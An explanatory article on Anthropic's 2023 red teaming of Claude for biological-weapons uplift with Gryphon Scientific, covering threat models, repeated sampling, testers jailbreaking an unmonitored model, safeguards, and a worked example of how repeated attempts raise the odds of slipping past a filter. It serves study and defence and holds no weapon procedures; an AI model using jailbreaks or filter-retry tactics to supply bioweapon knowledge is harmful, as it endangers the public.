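# Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity red teaming of Claude and its bioweapons forecast to the US Senate

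## What happened in 2023, and what background does it need?

In the first half of 2023 the AI company Anthropic had biosecurity specialists, mainly from the firm Gryphon Scientific, spend more than 150 hours testing whether its Claude models could help someone make a biological weapon. On 25 July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the result to a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) warned that, without safeguards, AI systems might within two to three years supply all the knowledge a would-be attacker lacks. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. People still argue about the warning because the later evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI helps people mainly with work done on a computer, and that physical laboratory work remains a substantial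 barrier. It also cites researchers who think that specialists overrate the laboratory barrier and that the tests so far understate the danger. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question, in which novices try to build a weapon with and without AI.

### Anthropic and Claude in mid-2023

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, and by July 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, was backing it, as Silicon Republic reported at the time. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, by co-founder Kaplan (2023), dates the company to 2021 and describes it as an AI safety and research company. Anthropic was also selling an assistant, Claude, which it first offered broadly on 14 March 2023 after some months of closed trials with business partners, according to its *Introducing Claude* (2023).

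Claude 2 followed on 11 July, two weeks before the hearing, and anyone in the United States or Britain could use it through a public website. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), reports that the model accepted hundreds of pages of text at once and scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. On the standard test for American graduate schools, it beat 90% of applicants in reading and writing but was only about average in quantitative reasoning. On Anthropic's own set of harmful requests, it was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless answers. The company added that no model is immune to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's restrictions.

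Claude is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers commonly build such models in two stages, which the *GPT-4 System Card* describes for OpenAI's models. First, the model learns to predict how passages continue, using an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Then the developer trains the model further on people's judgements of which answers are better, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them.

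Such a model can learn biology without anyone setting out to teach it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions, so the model picks up virology along with everything else. The same process also produces fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. An expert may spot a wrong answer and ignore it, but a beginner following a long series of instructions may not notice until the work fails, and even then may not know why.

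### Red teaming, uplift, tacit knowledge and safeguards

Red teaming means testing a system by having people try to make it do harm, so that its developer finds the weaknesses first. Testers ask a chatbot for things it ought to withhold, then judge whether its replies are accurate and useful. In biology the judging is the hard part, because a layperson can't tell a correct answer from one that is plausible but wrong. Anthropic therefore went to Gryphon, whose testers had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity, according to Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*.

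Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A red team can establish that a model gives dangerous answers, but this doesn't show that the answers help an attacker, since the same facts may be in a library. Suppose one group of students has a search engine, and another has a search engine and a chatbot. If both groups succeed equally often, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's replies look alarming.

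Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. The debate centres on novices, meaning people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no specialist experience with pathogens. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth.

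Researchers who measured uplift by studying real weapons work, or who published the results, could inadvertently breach national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons. They often use harmless proxies instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on risks from AI. So nearly every figure for uplift comes from a proxy, and part of the disagreement is about how good the proxies are.

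Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as noticing why a cell culture is failing. Anthropic uses the term for both skills that are hard to describe, like reading the subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready, and received wisdom that laboratories pass on but leave out of their written protocols. OpenAI and Gryphon later built a multiple-choice test on the second kind, which can be put into words. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), some of the questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. Because knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice question is not wholly tacit, a high score is stronger evidence that a model has absorbed a good deal of laboratory lore than it is of what happens when a beginner uses the equipment.

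Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, ban accounts, and run classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block those they rate as dangerous. Developers also guard the weights against theft, because anyone who holds them can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published.

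Amodei's forecast was about AI without adequate safeguards. The 2023 study was designed to examine what a model could do with its protections off, which is different from what a member of the public can get out of it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the specialists used a version of Claude without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools.

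### The stages of a weapon and the role of expertise

Analysts usually divide the route to a biological weapon into broad stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, producing enough of it, preparing it for use and delivering it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* uses almost the same five stages, under the names ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon's questions for Claude also covered the whole route.

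The need for expertise has seemed to offer protection because an attacker must succeed at every stage to have a weapon. The stages also require different kinds of training. Casagrande noted that an experienced researcher would have had no formal training in some of the later ones. A state programme can hire a specialist for each stage, but a lone attacker has to find all of that knowledge somewhere. Few people have it, few people want to cause mass death, and the hope has been that hardly anyone belongs to both groups.

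Suppose someone must complete a chain of five independent stages and has an even chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is $0.5^5$, about 3%. An adviser who makes one stage certain raises that only to about 6%, while one who lifts every stage to 90% raises it to 59%. These figures are invented and ignore the fact that real attackers can retry a failed step, so they are not estimates of real risk, but they illustrate how much more filling all of the gaps helps than filling some. Amodei told the Senate that the models of 2023 could fill some of the gaps, unreliably, and that those of 2025 or 2026 might fill all of them.

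Besides knowledge, an attacker needs equipment and controlled materials and has to carry out difficult procedures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the view of some experts that these other requirements remain serious barriers for novices. Anthropic replies that the material requirements have been getting easier to meet for reasons unrelated to AI, as supplies become cheaper and laboratory kits more standard. If so, protection depends more than it used to on attackers' lack of know-how, and removing that barrier would do more harm.

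Researchers disagree about whether AI is eroding this barrier. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, raised the possibility that language models are materially lowering one of the most important historical barriers to these weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), published the same month, reported a trial in a physical laboratory and cautioned that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with laboratory work. The two findings are compatible, but researchers dispute which is the better guide to a real attempt.

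### Precursors

OpenAI had already done similar testing. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe GPT-4 before its release, and it published a summary in the system card of March 2023. Some of the experts examined nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. This was a rough, early measurement of uplift. OpenAI thought the information was most useful to people without formal scientific training. But many answers were wrong or too vague to act on, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for anyone to obtain such a weapon, since information is only one of several things needed.

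Reactions at the time were fairly calm. Gaulkin (2023) interviewed Lauren Kahn, who had spent about ten hours testing GPT-4 and "didn't think it was that scary", for *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kahn's subjects were conflict, hacking and disinformation, so this is not much reassurance about biology. Comments from two outside experts were closer to the later dispute. John Burden of the University of Cambridge doubted that doing the research was the biggest obstacle to acquiring such weapons, but worried that a model could cut the time it takes. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, observed that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials.

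Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, had also raised a version of this worry with Congress. He spoke to the House intelligence committee on 28 February 2023 about synthetic biology and AI as threats to national security, according to RAND (2023), and testified to the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the grave challenges for which the country was unprepared, and asked for more investment in biodefence. Amodei cited this testimony in July but stressed a different danger. Matheny had stressed that AI might help design pathogens worse than any in nature, which is mostly a worry about capable actors, whereas Amodei emphasised how many more people might become able to mount an attack at all.

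Matheny also said that the expertise needed to assess AI sits in private companies, which have rarely used it for national security. The White House took a step towards changing that on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, for dangers that included biosecurity, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the fuller text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to pay particular attention to the ways AI can "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development. The promises were voluntary, and those about particular models covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market. Claude 2, released ten days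 before the agreement, was on the list of existing models that a new one had to surpass.

### Timeline

- February 2023: Gryphon Scientific starts red teaming language models, after an approach from Anthropic.
- 8 March 2023: Matheny testifies to the Senate.
- 14 March 2023: Anthropic releases Claude. OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card the same month.
- 11 July 2023: Anthropic releases Claude 2.
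- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- 25 July 2023: Amodei gives the forecast to the Senate subcommittee, with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio as fellow witnesses, as the hearing page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) shows.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic publishes a short public account of the red teaming.
- September 2023: Anthropic issues its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.
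- 6 December 2023: Casagrande describes Gryphon's side of the work in a statement for a Senate forum.
- 25 January 2024: RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) publicises an exercise in which teams with a language model produced attack plans no more viable, to any statistically significant degree, than those of teams with the internet alone.
- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third safety level of its policy, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The company calls this a precaution, because it can no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.
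- 18 June 2025: OpenAI expects its coming models to reach the "high" risk level in its own safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).
- July 2025: The forecast window opens, two years after the testimony.
- October 2025: An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) includes the judgement that AI could soon help users develop biological weapons, on evidence that "remains limited and contested".
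- February 2026: Researchers publish the computer-based study and the laboratory trial of novices.
- July 2026: The forecast window closes.

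## How was the red teaming carried out?

Outsiders know the procedure mainly from two short accounts by people who took part. Anthropic published its own on 26 July 2023, the day after Amodei testified. Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair, submitted his to a Senate forum on 6 December. Anthropic wrote mostly about how it organised the work, and Casagrande about the questions his staff asked. The accounts fit together fairly well, but Casagrande was summarising work for several AI developers and often wrote about leading language models in general, so it isn't always clear which of his remarks apply to Claude. Kaplan also gave the forum a statement for Anthropic, but added nothing about how the biology study worked.

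In rough outline, Anthropic and the specialists first decided what kinds of help would be dangerous. Gryphon wrote a set of questions covering every step toward a weapon. The specialists learned how to get good answers from the model, asked it each question repeatedly and judged the replies. Anthropic used their knowledge to build tests it could repeat on later models. Gryphon then worked with Anthropic again on a wider survey of possible misuse.

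### The testers

Anthropic's post described the testers as "top biosecurity experts" and did not name Gryphon in its text. In an October overview of its safety practices, Anthropic still referred only to a third party it hired to test for misuse relevant to national security. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) named the firm in November, and Casagrande confirmed its role in December.

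Casagrande is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). At least one of his testers had completed a postdoctoral fellowship in a laboratory that studies a virus capable of causing a pandemic. This person could compare the models' advice on failed procedures with first-hand experience, which is about as good a check as is possible without laboratory work.

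Bloomberg Law's article opens with Casagrande carrying a box of test tubes into the White House to show officials what a chatbot could teach someone to make. This well-known story comes from a different project, so the box is not evidence about Claude. According to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, the scientist Kevin Esvelt prepared such a box in 2023 with help from ChatGPT, and a colleague took it to the meeting.

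Gryphon Scientific was selling the same expertise to others. In slides pitching for work on a US intelligence research programme, it listed leading model developers, the US government and a G7 government as clients for its work on AI and biological threats. A firm that sells advice about a risk benefits when its clients take the risk seriously. That is no reason to think Gryphon exaggerated, but it does make an independent check more desirable. In its July post, Anthropic itself called for new, impartial third parties to run tests of this sort.

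### Deciding what would count as dangerous

Before testing, Anthropic and the specialists defined threat models, which are descriptions of how someone might cause harm. Anthropic says this meant deciding what kind of information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate the model must be, and how often, before its answers matter. Because an attacker has to get many steps right, a model that is reliably right about a series of dull technical points may help far more than one that produces a single alarming paragraph.

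Amodei explained the choice of subject in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought people had misunderstood what the company had done. Anyone could get a chatbot to produce frightening text about a disease, he said, but much of it was available through Google and didn't worry him. The specialists had instead worked through the entire process an attacker would have to follow, looking for steps where a search engine would not be enough. Some of these steps require knowledge scattered across many textbooks, and others require tacit knowledge that no textbook contains, such as which mistake caused a particular laboratory failure.

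This was a sensible way to focus the study because it directed the testers to the knowledge most likely to be holding an attacker back and gave them a reason to discount answers that merely sounded dangerous. However, the specialists relied on their own judgement to decide which knowledge was easy to get and which was missing. Nobody reported testing which steps novices could work out with only a search engine.

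Anthropic also hasn't published the levels of accuracy and frequency that the group chose. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether Claude crossed a threshold set in advance or whether the specialists decided its answers were worrying only after reading them.

### The interface and the model specialists

The specialists used the unmonitored version of Claude through a secure interface that Anthropic had built for the purpose. The public product has monitoring tools to catch people who ask about biological weapons, which would have interfered with the study because the specialists needed to ask such questions.

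A model trained to refuse some requests can still refuse them when the monitoring is turned off. Anthropic reported that the specialists learned to jailbreak the model, which suggests that it still refused at least some requests. The company was more explicit about later trials, described in 2025, in which it gave participants a version of Claude "with safeguards removed". If the 2023 model kept some of its refusal training, a poor answer could have meant either that it lacked the knowledge or that the testers had failed to get the knowledge out of it. In the second case, the study would have understated what the model could do.

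Anthropic had run into a harmless version of this problem in a test for social bias. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some of the company's models got a perfect score. One of the test's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. Anyone scoring answers about weapons has to make the same check, because a refusal and a wrong answer both look like a lack of dangerous knowledge.

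This is partly why biologists were paired with people who understand language models. A virologist can recognise a correct answer but may not know how to get one from a model, and a model specialist has the opposite difficulty. The wording of a question can matter a lot, and Anthropic found that even trivial changes to the format of a standard multiple-choice test, such as a different style of bracket around the options, could shift a model's accuracy by about 5%. The company had also let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, audit its models for other dangerous abilities. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

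A decorated virologist working with an AI company's engineers can show developers what they need to guard against. The information they extract from a model may also be a fair guide to what a patient and skilled user could get, but it is much weaker evidence of what other users could get, such as a beginner working alone on a public website.

### How long the testing took

The project took more than 150 hours over about six months, according to Anthropic's post. Anthropic recommends that biologists and model specialists together spend 100 hours or more on a subject to understand what a model can really do.

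The 150 hours amount to just under four weeks of full-time work for one person, or about six hours a week if spread evenly over half a year. Amodei told Patel that the specialists had worked "very intensively", which fits the figure if they worked in bursts or if the total leaves out planning and analysis. Anthropic did not explain how it counted the hours, so a one-hour session with three people might count as one hour or three.

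This effort was more specialised than the red teaming Anthropic had published before, which relied on crowdworkers. But a determined attacker could spend months with a model, so the testers may well have missed things the attacker would find.

### Gryphon's questions

Casagrande gives the fullest description of the testing. Gryphon wrote what he calls a rubric, a set of several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, covering every stage of the route to a weapon and the planning of the attack. With a fixed list, testers have to record the failures too, and they can put the same questions to another model. Testers who chat freely with a model tend to follow up whatever looks interesting, and may end up with a few memorable exchanges without knowing how typical they are.

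Gryphon asked every question at least ten times, because a language model does not give the same answer each time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same model may explain something correctly once and give a false explanation the next time.

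Suppose that a model answers a certain question correctly 20% of the time, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets ten attempts in a row wrong is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

A tester who asked once would probably conclude that the model couldn't answer, but one who asked ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one right answer. More generally, if the model is right with probability $p$, then $n$ attempts produce at least one right answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Ten attempts produce at least one right answer only 40% of the time if the model is right once in 20 attempts, and only about 10% of the time if it is right once in 100.

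Ten attempts also measure a model's reliability only roughly. If two answers out of ten are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Ten attempts can separate a question the model nearly always gets right from one it usually gets wrong, but they can't rank the questions in between. For a comparison with simulated earlier versions of the models, Gryphon used more than a dozen questions and 10,000 repetitions.

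### Why a right answer in ten is not the same as help

In the example, ten attempts produce two right answers and eight wrong ones on average. Gryphon's virologists could pick out the right ones. A beginner who can't tell which answers are right and chooses at random has a 20% chance of choosing correctly, the same as if he had asked only once.

The gap widens when someone needs several correct answers. If a model has a 20% chance of answering each of five questions correctly, a tester who asks each question ten times has a 57% chance of getting at least one correct answer to each. A beginner who asks each question once and believes the reply has a chance of $0.2^5$, about one in 3,000, of being right on all five. An expert reading the tester's transcript could truthfully report that the model had supplied every answer, even though the beginner would almost certainly have failed.

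These numbers are invented, and real beginners have some ways to check the model's answers. If the wrong answers all differ and the right ones agree, a beginner can find the right one by asking repeatedly and looking for the most common answer. A beginner can also look things up, or try something and see whether it works. None of this helps much if the model keeps making the same plausible mistake, because the most common answer will then be wrong.

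Reliability also matters a great deal. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the beginner's chance of five right answers rises to 77%, and having an expert choose among the answers no longer makes much difference. It helps that Casagrande reported separately whether the models could answer a question at least sometimes and whether they answered it correctly nearly always. The questions they nearly always got right are a better guide to the danger from novices. If one expects the next model to be more reliable, it is more relevant to know which questions the models could answer at least sometimes, since this shows what knowledge they already contain.

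### Turning expert questions into repeatable tests

Anthropic used biology as a trial run for a procedure that it could repeat for other dangers and other models. Specialists are scarce and developers release new models every few months, so nobody could spend another 150 hours of expert time on each version. Anthropic planned to have the specialists turn their knowledge into tests, and to build software that could run the tests on any model.

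By the end of the project Anthropic had developed what it called quantitative evaluations, but it didn't describe them. Some of the marking must have been automatic or based on a sample of answers, because reading 10,000 answers at a minute each would take a person 167 hours, more than Anthropic reported for the specialists' whole effort. If Gryphon asked each of its dozen or more questions 10,000 times, which is the more natural reading of Casagrande's statement, there were at least 120,000 answers. Neither organisation has explained how it marked them, or how often any automatic marks agreed with a virologist's.

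Casagrande wrote in December that Gryphon was still building such tests with several developers, so that they could check their models continually and keep unsafe ones from the public. In October, Anthropic had called red teaming "more art than science" and said the process was not yet standardised. This limits what anyone can learn about trends from the 2023 study. To show that one model is more dangerous than another, a tester has to give both the same questions under the same conditions, and the conditions change if the expert gets better at jailbreaking between tests.

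Automated tests cover only what the experts thought to ask. A model might become useful to an attacker in a way that no question covers, for instance by keeping track of a long project or noticing an error that the user never mentioned. Anthropic seems to have been aware of this, since it planned further experiments with models that could use tools or handle images and did not propose to stop using specialists.

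### The workshops on other kinds of misuse

The questions on Gryphon's list all concerned making and using a biological weapon. Casagrande thought this was too narrow a view of how people might misuse biology, so Gryphon worked with Anthropic again to broaden it. The firm held a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them which kinds of misuse were dangerous, and whether people were currently prevented from carrying them out by gaps in knowledge that a future model might fill.

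The resulting list included damage to ecosystems, harm to an ethnic minority's quality of life, and disruption of the part of the economy that depends on biology. It also covered threats to laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and attempts to reconstruct details removed from sensitive scientific documents. Several of these would kill few people or none, so a company that looked only for mass-casualty weapons could easily miss them.

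The workshops collected expert opinion so that Anthropic would know what to train its models not to help with. They are evidence of what specialists feared in 2023. Unlike the 150 hours of testing, they did not test Claude, so they add no evidence of what the model could do.

### What Anthropic and Gryphon did not publish

Amodei told the Senate that he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered senators private briefings. Anthropic also briefed officials and other AI companies. When Semafor asked about the experiments in November, the company declined to comment further. The public record therefore has several gaps, and the need for secrecy explains some of them better than others.

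| Detail | What is public | Does secrecy explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | There were several dozen, on broad stages of the route to a weapon | Yes. A list of the crucial gaps in an attacker's knowledge would be useful to an attacker |
| The scores | General descriptions in words | For individual questions, yes. For overall totals, hardly |
| The grading rules | Almost nothing | For the correct answers, yes. For the number of graders and how often they agreed, no |
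| The number of testers | More than 150 hours of work in total | No, though testers may have good reasons to keep their names private |
| The exact model versions | Claude, and in Gryphon's case other models too | No |
| A comparison group | Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine as future work | No. The red teaming did not include one |

There were strong reasons to withhold the questions and answers. Gryphon had picked the points where an attacker would be most likely to get stuck. Publishing scores for individual questions could also do harm, by showing attackers which of the model's answers they could trust. Anthropic also raised legal concerns in October, noting that a model might output information whose circulation the law restricts, and that testers with security clearances may be unable to tell a developer everything they find. It did not say whether either problem had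 arisen in the biology study.

It is harder to see how disclosing the number of testers or the version of Claude they used could help anyone build a weapon. The study began in about February, before Anthropic first offered Claude broadly, and ended in the month that Claude 2 came out, so the testers could have used several versions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a finding applies to the model released to the public in July. Commercial caution may explain why the version was omitted, or perhaps nobody thought to include it.

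Anthropic's later reporting shows how much a developer can safely disclose. In 2025 it described trials in which people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Claude. Biodefence experts then marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic published both groups' scores, and the number of participants in a small laboratory pilot (eight), without publishing any of the plans.

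McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, because developers' reports often contain too little for outsiders to judge how rigorous the tests were. That concern applies equally to Anthropic's blog post of July 2023, although it would be unfair to mark the post against a later checklist, particularly one written for a different kind of test.

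Private disclosure partly substitutes for public reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) says that several developers now share many details of their tests with chosen outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, but argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. The officials Anthropic briefed in 2023 may have seen enough to form their own view, but everyone else had to rely on the word of Anthropic and the firm it hired.

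## What did the testers find, and what did the study not measure?

The testers found that Claude could sometimes answer questions about making a biological weapon as well as an expert. It also made many mistakes, and nobody tested whether the good answers would have made an attack more likely to succeed. Both published accounts of the work acknowledge this, although Casagrande's is more alarming.

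### How good the answers were

Anthropic's main finding was that its models could sometimes produce detailed, accurate and useful knowledge at an expert level. This happened rarely in most of the areas the specialists examined, but often in some. The company didn't say which areas were which, so the finding is hard to interpret. Frequent good answers would add much more danger at the stage where attackers usually fail than at a stage most of them could manage anyway.

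Casagrande wrote that the models gave useful and accurate information about every step of the route to a weapon. They often made errors or invented things, but they answered almost all of Gryphon's questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. He thought an experienced scientist could learn about the later stages, while someone with less training could get help with the earlier stages and with failed laboratory procedures. The tester who had done postdoctoral work on a pandemic-capable virus judged that the models' advice on common problems with it was at postdoctoral level. Casagrande told Semafor that the models were much more capable at science than he had expected.

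Casagrande was counting the questions that the models could answer at all ("almost all questions, at least sometimes"), whereas Anthropic was describing how often a good answer appeared ("rarely, in most areas"). The first description sounds far worse, but both can be true of the same model. Suppose a model answers 30 of 40 questions correctly a quarter of the time, and the other ten 95% of the time. If testers ask each question ten times, they should get at least one right answer to about 38 of the 40, even though three-quarters of the answers to those 30 questions are wrong.

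Some of the difference may be real. Anthropic was writing about expert-level answers, which is a stricter standard than accuracy, while Casagrande wrote more than four months later and about several companies' models. But he also wrote that models able to "truly aid misuse" might be available if Gryphon repeated its study a year later, which implies that he thought, much as Anthropic did, that the models of 2023 couldn't yet do this.

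### Larger and newer models

For predicting the models of 2025 or 2026, the rate of improvement mattered more than the quality of the answers in 2023. Anthropic found indications that larger models were more capable in this field. Gryphon worked with the developers to test versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and these were significantly worse at answering its questions. Casagrande concluded that the next generation would make fewer mistakes. He wrote that if Gryphon had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have judged the risk to be low, because the models of that time did not understand scientific concepts.

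Neither organisation published the size of the improvement, and the word "significantly" doesn't reveal it. With 10,000 answers to a question from each of two versions, and accuracy somewhere near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. A gap of only 1.4 points would therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Casagrande may simply have meant that the older versions were much worse, and his remark about the earlier study suggests so, but readers have only the remark to go on.

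It is also unclear how the developers simulated the older models. If they used smaller models as stand-ins, Anthropic's finding about size and Gryphon's finding about age may be the same evidence reported twice. The direction of the trend is easy to believe either way, but its pace is much less certain, and a forecast of two to three years depends on that pace.

Anthropic added its opinion that access to tools could make models more capable in biology, but it had not yet run the experiments with tool-using models.

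### From good answers to uplift

Anthropic also concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could let that person do things they otherwise couldn't. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". These are claims about uplift, which the study could not measure.

The study had no group using only a search engine, and nobody in it attempted a task. It produced information about how often the model's answers were right, but it didn't measure uplift. A high rate of right answers doesn't guarantee uplift, and a model that is usually wrong can still provide some if the user can recognise the occasional good answer.

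The specialists tried to allow for search engines by concentrating on knowledge that is hard to find. Amodei told the Senate that some steps require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. But a language model is trained on text, so most of what it can supply must either be written down somewhere or follow from things that are. How much it adds to a search engine therefore depends on how long a determined person would need to find that knowledge and piece it together, and people who have known an answer for decades aren't necessarily good judges of that.

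No novices took part either. Gryphon based its questions on the critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, which a novice would have to discover alone, and knowing what to ask is a large part of expertise. Casagrande made a related point about a small planning exercise that RAND ran with Gryphon's help. He wrote that many participants were unfamiliar with language models and may not have consulted them when they should have.

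No one tested the model's advice in a laboratory, where a beginner's lack of tacit knowledge would matter most. Outside critics soon made this one of their main objections.

Casagrande wrote that the red teaming alone could not determine whether the knowledge would enable an attack, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. He called the lack of large enough comparisons "a major shortcoming" of Gryphon's work so far. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine as a very important experiment to run repeatedly, on both current and future models. Anthropic said this experiment would measure how much faster people could work towards causing harm. That would test the first of its two claims. To test the second, that a model makes otherwise impossible tasks possible, researchers would also have to record who succeeds.

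Anthropic's wording changed within three months. In October 2023 it contributed a case study to *What is red teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The case study repeats July's findings about expert-level answers almost word for word. But it applies the claim that models could speed up an attacker to "future generations" of models, and it omits the estimate of a small effect today. Anthropic didn't explain the change, which may just be editing for length. The October version fits the evidence a little better, since it doesn't imply that anyone had measured an effect in 2023.

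"Likely small" was therefore an educated guess, though probably a good one. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, from March 2025, describes a small controlled study in which the company's latest model gave novices some uplift on a weapons-related task, but even the best plan from someone using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The models that Gryphon tested were well over a year older and presumably helped less.

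### The safeguards of 2023

By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had added protections to the public version of Claude: filters, changes to training, and action against users who broke its rules.

The changes to training relied on Constitutional AI. In this method, developers write a set of principles, and a model, instead of a person, checks whether answers from the model being trained fit them. Training then favours the answers that do. Amodei described this process to the senators as a loop. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he also warned them that a model given a principle won't necessarily follow it, and that the method was not yet perfect.

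Anthropic used this method to make its models less likely to answer potentially harmful questions about biology. This is difficult because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask some of the same questions. A model that refused to discuss viruses would be safer but of little use to the researcher. Anthropic reported that straightforward changes made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology, and that this "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs.

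Anthropic intended the filters, which were classifiers, to make it harder for someone to collect all the expert-level answers that an attack would need. A filter can help with this even if it misses many dangerous questions. If it blocks half of them at random and an attacker needs answers to five, the chance that all five get through on the first attempt is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

If the attacker can ask each question three times, however, the chance rises to $(1-0.5^3)^5$, or about 51%. This is one reason to combine filters with enforcement: a company that notices the blocked questions and closes the account takes away the extra attempts. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had built systems to identify and disrupt users who tried to violate its Acceptable Use Policy. The numbers in this example are invented, and real filters don't miss at random, so an attacker who gets one kind of question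 through may get similar ones through too.

Anthropic published no figures for how well the safeguards worked. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how often the protected model still gave dangerous answers, how often it did so for someone skilled at jailbreaking, and how often it turned away legitimate scientists. Neither Anthropic nor Gryphon reported running the obvious test, which was to put Gryphon's questions to the protected model and compare the answers with the original ones. Anthropic must still have had some measurement or impression behind the word "meaningfully". It did announce that Claude 2 was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless answers, and it said in October that people found models trained with Constitutional AI more harmless than models that people had red teamed, a result it called surprising. Both claims were about harmful requests in general.

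The safeguards also covered only Anthropic's own service. The company suspected that if developers released sufficiently capable open-weight models, attackers could adapt them to get dangerous biological knowledge. Amodei added that attackers might steal a model or build one themselves. For these reasons, Anthropic wanted other developers to know what it had found.

### The disclosure pilot

Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic was piloting a "responsible disclosure process" with other AI companies to share information about risks and ways to reduce them. He expected many of the remedies to be simple to adopt. The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The analogy is imperfect because describing a software flaw does little harm once it has been repaired, while a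 list of the dangerous questions that language models answer well would remain sensitive for as long as anyone could run such a model.

The Frontier Model Forum was founded on 26 July 2023, the same day as Anthropic's post, according to the dates on the Forum's *Publications* page. Its founders promised to set up secure ways of sharing information about risks and, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement, to follow best practices for responsible disclosure in fields such as cybersecurity. So Anthropic's pilot and the new industry body started with much the same purpose.

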